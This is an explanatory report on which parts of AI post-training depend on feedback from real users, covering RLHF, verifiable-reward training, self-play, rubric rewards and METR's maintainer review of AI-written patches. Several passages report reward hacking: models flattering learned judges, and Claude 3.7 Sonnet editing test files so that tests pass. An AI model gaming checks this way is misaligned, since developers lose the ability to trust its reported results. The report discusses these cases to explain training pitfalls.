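# Which Parts of AI Progress Depend on Feedback from Real Users

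## What user feedback is and where it enters the making of a model

User feedback is information that people produce while using a model for their own purposes and that the developer then uses to improve it. Examples include a programmer deleting half the code an assistant wrote and someone clicking the thumbs-down button under a chatbot's answer. Paid raters, hired experts and testers also judge models, but they do it because the developer asks them to. A company can hire more raters next week, but to get users it has to release something people want to use and then wait for them to use it.

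Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, also learn from sources other than users. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how engineers run the later stages of training, divides feedback into human preferences, judgments by AI evaluators, and outcomes that a program can verify, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests. That grouping puts users and paid raters in the same category, which is fine for running the software but doesn't help in working out how much AI progress would continue without users. Companies want to know this so they can judge what a large user base is worth. It also matters to forecasters because, if AI systems come to do most AI research, the pace may depend on whether each new system has to be released to the public before its developers can build the next one.

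### How a model is made, and who supplies the signal

Training starts with pretraining, in which a neural network learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large amount of text. The resulting base model has learned a lot but is awkward to use. The training guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that a base model given a quiz question may continue with another quiz question, because quiz questions in its training text tend to come in lists. People wrote most of that text, in blogs, manuals, forums and code, but not as users of a model.

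Post-training covers everything after pretraining and turns the text predictor into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate examples of a request paired with a good answer. For ChatGPT, the good answers come from people and from existing models, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an unusually detailed account of how the company updates the product. Users can supply the requests. When a user rewrites a bad reply into a good one, that correction could also serve as an answer.

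In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model produces responses to a prompt, something scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The role of user feedback depends mostly on what does the scoring. If the task has a checkable result, a program can score the responses, which is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). An AI judge can also score them by following instructions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer collects people's choices between answers, trains a *reward model* to predict which answer people would prefer, and uses its predictions as the score. Developers can combine these methods, and OpenAI at one point added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to its reward signals.

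*Reward hacking* means raising a training score in a way that doesn't serve its purpose, and it can happen with any score. According to *What Broke & Why*, a learned judge is open to it because flattery and padding can raise the scores it gives.

OpenAI then evaluates the model on fixed sets of test questions in mathematics, coding and chat, has experienced staff try it out to get a feel for it, and checks its safety. Next comes an *A/B test*, a randomised comparison of two versions of a product on real users. OpenAI gives the new model to a small number of ChatGPT users and looks at their ratings, their choices between answers shown side by side and their patterns of use. The earlier stages could in principle run without users, but an A/B test requires them.

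Finally, the developer releases the model to everybody, and use reveals things that the tests missed. *Deployment latency* is the time from releasing a model to having a usable signal from its users, and it depends on the signal. OpenAI finished rolling out one update on a Friday in April 2025 and by Sunday had concluded from early use that the model's behaviour was wrong. User churn, meaning people leaving the product, would presumably take much longer to measure. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions churn as a possible training signal for tasks that lack a clear score.

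Developers run these stages in a loop. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), production teams keep revising their preference data, evaluation prompts, safety policies and reward models. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o, which was then ChatGPT's main model, in roughly its first year.

### Tasks, judgments and discoveries

What users put into this loop comes in three forms, and a substitute for one of them may be no substitute for another.

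A *task* is a prompt. It shows what people want done and how they ask for it, but not what they think of the answer.

A *judgment* is an opinion of an answer, and it can be explicit or implicit. Explicit feedback, which is a rating or a choice between answers, is fairly clear but scarce. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 1–3% of users leave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and earlier work suggesting that asking too often makes people less satisfied. Implicit feedback is what a user does next, such as keeping an edit, rephrasing the request or leaving. Search engines have long learned from clicks, but a chatbot's answer seldom gives people anything to click on, so researchers need other signals. Chang and colleagues used mouse movements and eye gaze to predict which of two answers a person preferred, and were right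 64% of the time, compared with 55% from the text alone. However, their subjects were paid crowd workers rather than real users.

Users' next messages are a more obvious source of feedback. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) studied two public collections of chatbot conversations. It sorted feedback into one category for praise and four for complaints: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, pointing it out with a correction, and asking for clarification. In the conversations labelled by hand, more than half of the users' later messages contained feedback, and praise was rare. Praise was also not always a sign of a good response, since some users gave it when the model went along with a jailbreak, a prompt meant to get round its safeguards. One of the two collections comes from a website where people compare models, so many of its users are closer to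 amateur testers than to people with a job to get done.

Some complaints apply only to the person making them. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and afterwards adds that it should be vegan. That helps in answering this user but is no reason to give everyone vegan pasta. The researchers used a model to sort complaints from real conversations, and it classed 47.9% as relevant to anybody asking the same question. A human reviewer accepted 86.1% of a sample of its classifications. So roughly half of these complaints are about one person's wishes, and a developer who trains a general model on all of them will be training partly on noise.

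A *discovery* is a failure that nobody had thought to test for. Raters can judge only the answers that the developer shows them, and a test covers only the faults that its designer imagined. People using a model for their own purposes can run into failures that both miss. OpenAI thinks real-world use helps it find subtle faults, such as a change in tone. Some people look for failures deliberately. *Why collect data?*, a text on gathering data for public AI projects, includes jailbreak attempts and catalogues of hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up) in its list of useful contributions. The number of reports matters less for discoveries than for judgments, since one good report can be enough to alert the developer to a fault.

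### InstructGPT: users' tasks, contractors' judgments

In the best-known early case of RLHF, the tasks and the judgments came from different people. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned its base model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Many of the prompts came from customers who tried models on the company's Playground web page, where a notice told them that their prompts could be used for training. About 40 contractors, chosen with a screening test, supplied the judgments.

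| Step | Customers' prompts | Contractors' prompts | Source of the answers or scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1,430 | 11,295 | Contractors wrote the answers |
| Reward model | 26,584 | 6,623 | Contractors ranked the model's answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | 0 | The reward model scored the answers |

Customers' share of the prompts rises from 11% to 80% to 100%. It starts low because customers of plain GPT-3 did not often write instructions, so OpenAI paid contractors to write the first batch, partly based on uses that people had described when applying for access. After OpenAI released a first instruction-following model in beta in early 2021, it could collect instructions from customers and use them to improve the product.

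The contractors ranked between four and nine answers per prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs to learn from. For a prompt $x$ with a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, training the reward model $r$ meant minimising

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The gap between two scores therefore stands for how likely a contractor is to prefer one answer to the other. Reinforcement learning then looked for a model $\pi$ whose answers make the following as large as possible:

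$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

The second term penalises drift from the supervised model $\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}$, with $\beta$ setting the size of the penalty. The penalty is meant to limit the over-optimisation of the reward model that leads to reward hacking, but it did not prevent every fault. When someone asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, InstructGPT replied at length that nobody could accurately predict it. Ouyang and colleagues suspected this was partly because they had instructed contractors to reward humility.

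Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They even preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. But contractors judged the answers in both training and testing, and Ouyang and colleagues concede that someone who reads only a prompt can misunderstand what its writer wanted.

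The closest evidence of how much the customers' tasks mattered comes from comparing InstructGPT with versions of GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN and T0, two public collections of language tasks. Contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the supervised baseline 73% of the time, against about 30% for the FLAN model and 27% for the T0 model. Ouyang and colleagues attributed part of this gap to the mix of tasks. Public collections favour tasks that are easy to score, such as classification and question answering, which made up about 18% of customers' prompts, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. The test prompts also came from customers, which favours any model trained on similar ones. The supervised baseline, which beat both the FLAN and T0 models, was trained mostly on prompts that contractors wrote. Knowing what people ask for clearly helped, but the comparison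 doesn't show whether the prompts had to come from users.

### When a signal gates a gain

A signal *gates* a gain if developers cannot get the gain without it, or can get it only much later. Developers can depend on a signal to different degrees. It may be necessary, helpful but replaceable, or unused. If it is replaceable, raters, AI judges or checking programs could do the same work, perhaps less well or at a higher price. Knowing that a company collects user data rules out only the possibility that the data is unused. Telling whether the data is necessary or replaceable requires comparing training with the signal, without it, and with the best available substitute.

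Such comparisons are rare, and partial ones can mislead. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had models revise answers that users had complained about, with and without seeing the complaint. A large model fixed the fault in 89% of cases with the complaint and 70% without it, and a small model in 53% and 26%. A stronger model seems able to find most such faults without the complaint, but it still misses some. However, an AI judge decided what counted as fixed, and on these real conversations it agreed only weakly with human annotators (0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement). The experiment also didn't test a substitute for the user's complaint, such as an expert's comment, so it gives little evidence about whether users are necessary or just convenient.

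### Capability, product quality and alignment

This report also distinguishes three kinds of gains. *Capability* is what tasks a model can do, such as finding a bug in a program. *Product quality* is how well it serves its users, for example by explaining the bug in two sentences to someone who is short on time. *Alignment* is whether it behaves as its developers and the public intend, for example by admitting when it has not found the bug.

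With InstructGPT, product quality, capability and alignment moved separately. Contractors preferred its answers to GPT-3's, but its scores fell on some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation. Ouyang and colleagues call such a loss an "alignment tax", and they recovered most of it by mixing some pretraining back into the training. When told to be as biased as possible, InstructGPT produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size, so following instructions well made it a better product but, in this case, a less aligned model.

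The borders between capability, alignment and product quality are still blurry. A model that misreads a request looks incapable even if it could have done the task. Ouyang and colleagues count helpfulness as part of alignment and measure it mainly by contractors' preferences, but it could equally be called product quality. If a coding assistant learns to pass tests by tampering with them, its measured capability goes up while its alignment gets worse.

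### Two questions about every gain

For any particular gain, we can then ask whether users are a gate to it and whether it feeds back into AI research by making the next system quicker to build.

The second question comes from the debate over a *software intelligence explosion*. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* defines this as accelerating AI progress with a constant amount of computer hardware, sustained by AI systems that improve AI software. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, in *three types of intelligence explosion*, count training algorithms, synthetic data and post-training enhancements as software. Most user feedback enters during post-training. If the loop needs that feedback, deployment latency makes each round of improvement longer.

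Waiting for users slows AI research only if research needs an improvement that can't be made without them. If a more pleasant conversational manner needs users but does little for research, waiting for them delays the product without slowing research. If a skill matters a great deal to research but a program can check it, nobody has to wait. When research does need users, the wait may still be shorter than it sounds, because an AI company's own researchers use its models for their work, and their complaints reach the developer before any member of the public has seen the model.

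## Training on checkable tasks without any users

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program scores the model's answers, so developers can get results in seconds without releasing the model or waiting for customers to use it. If AI systems make large gains this way, those gains don't depend on users.

### One step of training

Published research on RLVR usually uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, Patel and Kourabi (2025) expect the largest AI companies to keep using private variants of an older algorithm. Like GRPO, these variants sample answers, score them and reinforce the better ones.

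Suppose the model writes 8 answers to one question, with some randomness so that they differ. A program compares each answer with the answer key and gives it a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Say 2 are right. The mean reward is then 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are, is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. GRPO turns each reward $r_i$ into an *advantage*, meaning how much better the answer did than the rest of its group:

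$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

The 2 right answers get (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and the 6 wrong ones get (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The update makes the right answers more probable and the wrong ones less probable, with a push proportional to the advantage. For a group of $G$ answers, training maximises

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big[\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{ref})\Big]$$

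where $\rho_i$ is the answer's probability under the updated model divided by its probability when the model wrote it. The clipping limits how far one batch can move the model. With $\varepsilon$ = 0.2, for example, training gains nothing more from a right answer once it has become 20% more probable. The last term penalises drift from a reference model, much as in InstructGPT.

Comparing answers within a group also adjusts for difficulty. If 7 of the 8 answers are right, each right answer gets an advantage of +0.38 and the wrong one gets −2.65, so the model learns more from the wrong answer than from any one right answer. If all 8 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, which *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as a critical weakness of the method. A developer therefore needs questions that the model gets right some of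 the time, and those questions change as the model improves.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The clearest example of training this way is R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO directly to a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. They skipped supervised fine-tuning because they suspected that human examples of reasoning would stop the model from finding better strategies of its own.

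The reward gave equal weight to accuracy and format. To score accuracy, a program compared the final answer to a maths problem with a reference answer or ran code against test cases. The model received the format reward for putting its reasoning between designated markers. DeepSeek did not use learned reward models here because its researchers had seen models exploit them during long training runs. They also excluded mathematical proofs because it is hard to check automatically whether a proof is correct.

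Each training step used 32 questions with 16 answers each, so the 10,400 steps produced about 5.3 million answers, and programs scored all of them. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students, accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each question raised accuracy to 86.7%. The model's answers also grew longer during training, and it began to check and revise its own work although nobody had shown it how.

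DeepSeek achieved a very large gain in mathematical reasoning without judgments from users or paid raters. It measured the gain itself, on AIME questions, whose short numerical answers suit the training method very well.

R1-Zero was not a good product, though. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, and it did poorly at writing and general questions. To make R1, the assistant it released, DeepSeek started again from the base model and added several things:

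- Annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same way, and people checked the results. DeepSeek describes the motive as mainly product-driven.
- A reward for staying in one language made the reasoning more readable, at the cost of slightly worse performance.
- A round of supervised fine-tuning mixed reasoning with other material, such as writing.
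- A last stage of reinforcement learning combined the checking programs with reward models for helpfulness and safety.

| Benchmark | R1-Zero | R1 before the last stage | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (maths) | 77.9 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 50.0 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
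| AlpacaEval 2.0 (preferred answers) | 24.7 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard (preferred answers) | 53.6 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

The additions barely changed the maths score, and the science score fell. Programming improved by almost 16 points, so the extra training improved more than style. But the largest gains came on AlpacaEval and ArenaHard, which measure whether a judge prefers the model's answer to another model's.

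Users had a small part in those gains. For the helpfulness reward model, DeepSeek collected 66,000 pairs of answers. Some of the prompts came from users who had agreed to share their data and the rest from public datasets, but all the judgments came from another of its models, DeepSeek-V3, which compared each pair four times with the order shuffled. DeepSeek-V3 used ArenaHard's prompt format for these comparisons, and both benchmarks also use an AI judge, so some of the improvement may come from learning what AI judges like. The table doesn't show how much of the improvement real users would notice.

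DeepSeek applied preference rewards only in the last 400 steps of a 1,700-step training stage, because using them for longer could lead to reward hacking. By contrast, it had trained with rewards from its checking programs for more than 10,000 steps.

### Models that write their own exercises

Even without raters, DeepSeek had to collect about 80,000 questions with checkable answers. Researchers have since tried to do without collected questions too. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had one model act as both a proposer that invents programming exercises and a solver that attempts them, with Python as the checker.

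Each exercise consists of a program, an input and an output, with one of them hidden. For a program that doubles a number and adds 1, the solver may have to predict that an input of 3 gives 7, find an input that produces 7, or write the program after seeing that 3 gives 7 and 5 gives 11. Python runs every proposed program twice and rejects it if it crashes or gives two different outputs. Running the program also gives the answer used for checking, so nobody has to know it in advance.

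The proposer gets no reward if the solver always succeeds or always fails. Otherwise, its reward is 1 minus the solver's success rate. The reward is therefore highest for exercises the solver rarely solves, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. A success rate of one in eight gives a reward of 0.875, and seven in eight gives 0.125.

Zhao and colleagues started with a 7-billion-parameter coding model and gave it a single seed program, which returns its input unchanged. After training, the model's average score rose from 56.6 to 61.6 on three programming tests and from 23.9 to 39.1 on six maths tests, although none of its exercises were maths problems. Its combined average of 50.4 was higher than those of comparable models trained on thousands of human-selected problems, the best of which scored 48.6. The strongest of those models still did better in maths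 alone, scoring 45.8, and when the starting model was Llama 3.1, training on human-selected problems gave slightly better results overall. The Llama version also occasionally produced reasoning that the researchers found alarming, and nothing in the reward discouraged this.

Later methods differ mainly in where the answer key comes from. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) describes Agent0, which has a solver that can use tools and treats the solver's most common answer as correct. This needs no outside answer key, but if the solver usually makes the same mistake, the system treats that mistake as correct. *The Chase Is the Curriculum, the Capture Anchors the Credit* (2026) keeps the program as checker and uses it to give partial credit, so the solver can learn from attempts that only partly succeed. *Explorer-Zero* (2026) applies a similar idea to long tasks. Its proposer builds them out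 of subtasks, and the system discards any task whose completion it cannot verify.

Self-play training has been harder to sustain than to start. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) reports that the central finding of this line of work is about stability, and that models left to talk to themselves for many turns drift towards the same few topics whatever the subject. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) argues that such a system improves only while its exercises contain something new that the model can learn.

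Two projects from 2026 extended the idea to tasks without a checkable answer. In *J-Zero* (2026), an AI judge trains alongside the proposer and solver. The judge learns from pairs of answers, and the researchers assume which one is better from how the system made them. For example, they assume that an answer the solver assembled from smaller parts beats one written in a single attempt. J-Zero kept improving for at least ten rounds, while competing methods got worse after two, and it beat them by 8.0 points on average on tasks without checkable answers. *G-Zero* (2026) has no judge and takes its signal from how much a hint changes the model's answer. It gained 3.74 points on AlpacaEval and 5.21 on the 2025 AIME. Both results suggest that some improvement in open-ended work is possible with no outside data. But the assumption that a longer process gives a better answer is a guess, and these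 systems cannot detect when people would prefer the short version.

### Does ease of checking explain where AI is strong?

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei generalizes from the success of RLVR. He claims that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. Checking a finished sudoku, for example, takes far less work than solving one. Other tasks are harder to check than to do. Anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence, but finding out whether it is healthy takes years.

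Wei considers a task easy to verify if people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result tracks real quality closely, and solutions can be ranked by how good they are. Developers can often create these conditions in advance, for example by writing an answer key or a thorough set of tests. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher whom Willison (2025) quotes, makes nearly the same claim and adds that it must be possible to reset the task and start a new attempt.

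User feedback meets most of these conditions poorly. People want different things, few of them leave ratings, signals can take days or longer to arrive, and a developer can't undo a customer's bad experience and try again. The one advantage of user feedback is scale, if the product is popular. This largely explains why developers would use a checker wherever they can get one, even if they have plenty of users.

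Progress in maths and code fits Wei's claim. Kourabi and Patel (2026) say in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of gains came from post-training and more reinforcement learning. Some of that post-training may have used feedback from ChatGPT's users, so some of the gains may have depended on them. In code, the best models of early 2025 resolved 40–52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real bug reports in open-source projects. *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, which has an AI system pick the best of several attempted solutions, reports 78.2% on the same test.

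However, Wei also says that benchmarks have difficulty becoming popular if they are hard to verify. If so, researchers mostly measure progress where checking is easy, and a long list of solved benchmarks is weak evidence about whether AI is improving elsewhere. The olympiad result also counts against a narrow reading of the claim. DeepSeek left proofs out of its training because it couldn't check them, yet Kourabi and Patel report that large amounts of maths and code data helped an OpenAI model win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where contestants have to write proofs. Either developers found better ways to check proofs or the skill carried over from problems with checkable answers.

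Models have also improved at work that has no answer key. GDPval, an OpenAI test, covers more than 1,000 tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a tax return or a set of slides. Experts compare the model's work with a human professional's and choose the better one. According to Kourabi and Patel, GPT-5.2 won or tied about 71% of these comparisons. Wei's claim covers such work only if "verifiable" includes work made partly checkable by rubrics that paid experts write, which is a much looser standard than being checkable by a program.

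lvwerra's *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier* offers a rival explanation, arguing that coding advanced because it is so rich in data, with 28 million public repositories (project folders), over a billion commits (recorded changes) and 500 million merged pull requests (accepted proposals for changes) each year. It argues that maths advanced once companies gathered good data. On this view, reinforcement learning may produce a skill first, but other developers can then copy it by training on the model's outputs, so checking is less fundamental than it looks.

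R1-Zero gives some evidence on whether pretraining data or the checker matters more. Its AIME score rose fivefold during reinforcement learning with no change to its pretraining data, so the data alone wasn't enough. But Guo and colleagues think the ability was largely latent in the base model, which had been trained on a great deal of maths and code. In *Absolute Zero*, the model trained on more code started behind in maths and finished ahead. Pretraining probably supplies a range of plausible attempts, and the checker selects among them. Neither requires much from the model's users.

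Science is a harder case because both explanations predict slow progress. Experiments take time to check, and published papers leave out most of the failed attempts and discussions that led to them.

### What people still supply

"Zero data" in the names of these methods means that people supplied no new training tasks, but the models had already learned from human writing. DeepSeek pretrained V3's base model on 14.8 trillion tokens, taken only from naturally occurring web pages and e-books. Some of those web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so R1-Zero may have indirectly learned a little from the human feedback used to train them.

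People also build the *environments*, simulated settings where a model attempts tasks and receives a score. According to Kourabi and Patel, more than 35 companies now sell them. Some hire developers to copy popular websites, at about $20,000 a site, so that agents can practise clicking through them. OpenAI has bought hundreds of these copies. Doctors, lawyers and accountants design tasks in their own fields and write the expected solutions or the grading criteria. Their contracts usually last at least three months. Barber and Denain, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year.

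Developers can partly automate the creation of checkable tasks. SWE-rebench, a pipeline for coding tasks, began with 450,000 pull requests from the code-sharing site GitHub. It kept only those with usable tests, then ran each one to check that at least one test failed before the human fix and that all the tests passed after it. That left 21,336 tasks, or about 5%. Another pipeline, SWE-smith, has a model plant bugs in working software, which produces many more tasks. The tasks from GitHub do begin with real people who reported a bug or wanted a feature. But those people were using the software and had no contact with the AI model, so an AI company can learn from their reports without having customers of its own.

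Kourabi and Patel describe data from a company's own users as another source of training tasks, one that lets the coding-tool makers Cursor and Windsurf train competitive models without the resources of the largest companies. Users seem replaceable as a source of tasks, since a company without them can pay engineers and experts instead, though building a good environment also takes time. Kourabi and Patel note that long tasks slow training further because each attempt can last for hours. They expect user behaviour to be the most valuable dataset in the end, but this is a prediction by industry analysts, not a measured result.

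### How far the skills carry over

Training on checkable tasks can improve skills the model wasn't trained on. *Absolute Zero* trained a model on programming exercises and it got better at maths, and Patel and Kourabi mention that OpenAI's o3 became good at working out where a photo was taken without specific training for it. Both of those tasks have right answers, and the results are weaker for writing and conversation.

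In *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026), a model trained on maths alone using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) improved a lot at maths but averaged only 22.6 on open-ended tests. Another model, trained on open-ended tasks by matching its answers against reference answers, also improved at maths, averaging 49.8. Training on a mixture gave the best balance, with 51.9 in maths and 30.7 on the open-ended tests.

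*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) varied only the kind of prompt and reward, keeping the algorithm and the number of prompts fixed. RLVR improved reasoning, but its gains in conversation levelled off far below those from RLHF. RLHF on open-ended prompts produced large gains in conversation, reasoning and coding.

This evidence shows that training for conversation needs a signal about what people prefer, but not that the signal has to come from users. The RLHF in the study used a learned reward model as its score, and a developer can fit a reward model to choices made by paid raters or, as DeepSeek did, by another model.

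### When the checker is wrong

A checker is useful only to the extent that it measures what the developer wants. Patel and Kourabi describe a robot arm that was meant to earn a reward by lifting a red block above a blue one. The checker measured the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm earned the reward by turning the block upside down. Language models do similar things with code. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes made every test pass by editing the test file instead of fixing the program.

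An outside evaluator noticed this behaviour, so finding it did not require many customers. Anthropic greatly reduced it in Claude 4 by improving the environments, clarifying the reward signals and monitoring training. But engineers tend to learn about a loophole only after a model has used it, and Patel and Kourabi think this behaviour is particularly hard to prevent in language models because they can act in so many ways. NIST, the US standards agency, says developers have to design training tasks carefully to avoid it.

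Even when code passes its tests legitimately, the tests can miss most of what makes code good. Keles points out that two people would be unlikely to write the same tests for the same system, because each test reflects what its author thought to specify.

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, studied the size of this gap (METR, 2026). It asked maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a software project, to review AI-written solutions to SWE-bench Verified issues. Four maintainers from three projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 patches by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. Of these patches, 265 had passed the automatic tests and 31 had failed. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch. They could accept it or request changes, and METR asked them to ignore missing tests, which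 favoured the models.

Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also had them review 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided every result by that figure. A model whose patches they accepted 34% of the time therefore scored 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with maintainers as judges than with the automatic grader.

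Maintainers rejected some patches for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions and, more seriously, others for breaking something else or not fixing the problem. Successive Anthropic models mostly went from failing the tests to passing them with poor code, and then to writing better code. GPT-5 was noticeably weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models. The models also seemed to improve more slowly by the maintainers' standard than by the tests, but when METR looked only at models that were the best available at their release, this difference was small and could easily have been chance.

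The models in METR's study had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review. METR does not claim that the models can't write acceptable patches, and thinks better prompting could fix many of the style problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later ones may do better.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI has pointed out that developers write the tests in a pull request to confirm one specific change, so the tests may reject a different solution that works just as well. METR found this problem in only one of the 27 issues it checked, but that is a small sample from three projects.

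### Users or better checkers?

METR recruited the maintainers in its study by cold email and paid them as reviewers. Four of them were enough to show what the tests had missed, without anyone releasing a product. An AI company can hire people like them, and it can also learn from its own engineers when they review its agents' code. So experts can provide the missing signal, at least for software. But they can't check answers as fast as a program can, and 5.3 million would be far too many for them to read.

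Better automatic checkers might close some of that gap. METR couldn't run the projects' own automatic checks on the old code, so the maintainers may have caught faults that existing tools would have found. AI judges can look for faults that those tools miss. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* finds that such judges become more accurate when they evaluate a solution repeatedly and assess separate criteria. But its coding results count a solution as correct if it passes the benchmark's tests, and patches that maintainers rejected had passed those same tests. Testing whether a judge can replace a maintainer would require comparing their decisions on the same patches, then training a model against the judge and checking whether the judge and maintainers still agree.

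Some of the gap would remain even then. The maintainers rejected almost a third of the human patches that their projects had once accepted, so there is often no single right answer for a checker to learn. Projects also have their own habits, and a model can't learn all of them from a general training signal, whether it comes from experts or from a million users. It may not have to, because a project's owners can write down how they want things done and the model can read that before it starts.

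## Replacing users in open-ended tasks

A project's owners can write down how they want things done because they already know what they want. Developers also use written criteria to train models on open-ended work such as medical advice, essays and conversation, where no program can check the answer. Reinforcement learning on maths and code improves conversation only up to a point, so open-ended training needs another source of judgments. A developer can get these without users by having an AI judge apply written criteria or its own preferences, or by training the assistant against a model that imitates users.

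### Turning a rubric into a reward

A *rubric* is a written list of criteria for scoring an answer. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics to train a 7-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. Each question had its own rubric of 7 to 20 criteria, and an AI judge decided which ones an answer met. If criterion $j$ has weight $w_j$, and $c_j$ is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 otherwise, the reward is

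$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

A maths problem with a known answer is a special case, with a single criterion that a program can check.

One of the medical questions describes a 65 kg patient whose blood is dangerously acidic and asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first, because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky. The table shows how two invented answers score on a shortened version of the rubric, using the weights from the experiments. Answer A calculates the full dose and recommends giving all of it. Answer B recommends 150 and explains why, but shows no calculation.

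| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the dose formula | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| Recommends about 150 units over four hours | 1.0 | 0 | 1 |
| Explains why to correct only partially at first | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| Shows the calculation, then the lower dose | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Explains what the blood values indicate | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
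| Mentions the risk of correcting too fast | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| Reward | 5.3 in total | 1.7/5.3 = 0.32 | 2.6/5.3 = 0.49 |

B correctly gets the higher reward. But if the judge carelessly gives A credit for the calculation under the fourth criterion, even though A never mentions the lower dose, A's reward rises to 2.4/5.3 = 0.45. The dangerous answer then scores almost as high as the safe one.

The rest of the training uses GRPO, as it does for maths, with 16 answers to each question. Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10. This worked better overall than adding up the criteria, but a single rating makes it harder to see why an answer got its score.

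Models trained with that single rating scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, on HealthBench than models whose judge rated answers without a rubric. HealthBench is a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. The gain on GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, was up to 7%. A generic rubric that applied the same criteria to every answer, such as whether it was concise and correct, did worse than rubrics written for each question.

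In a smaller experiment on where the useful information comes from, Gunjal and colleagues trained models on 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested them on 1,000 others.

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| AI judge rates the answer unaided | 23.9% |
| AI judge compares the answer with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without the reference answer | 32.0% |
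| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model from the reference answer | 35.9% |

Rubrics written by a model did about as well as the physicians' rubrics if the model could see a good answer. Rubrics written without one were hardly better than comparing answers with a reference, and using a larger model to write them helped only a little. The expertise therefore comes mainly from the reference answers, which experts or stronger models write, and none of it has to come from users.

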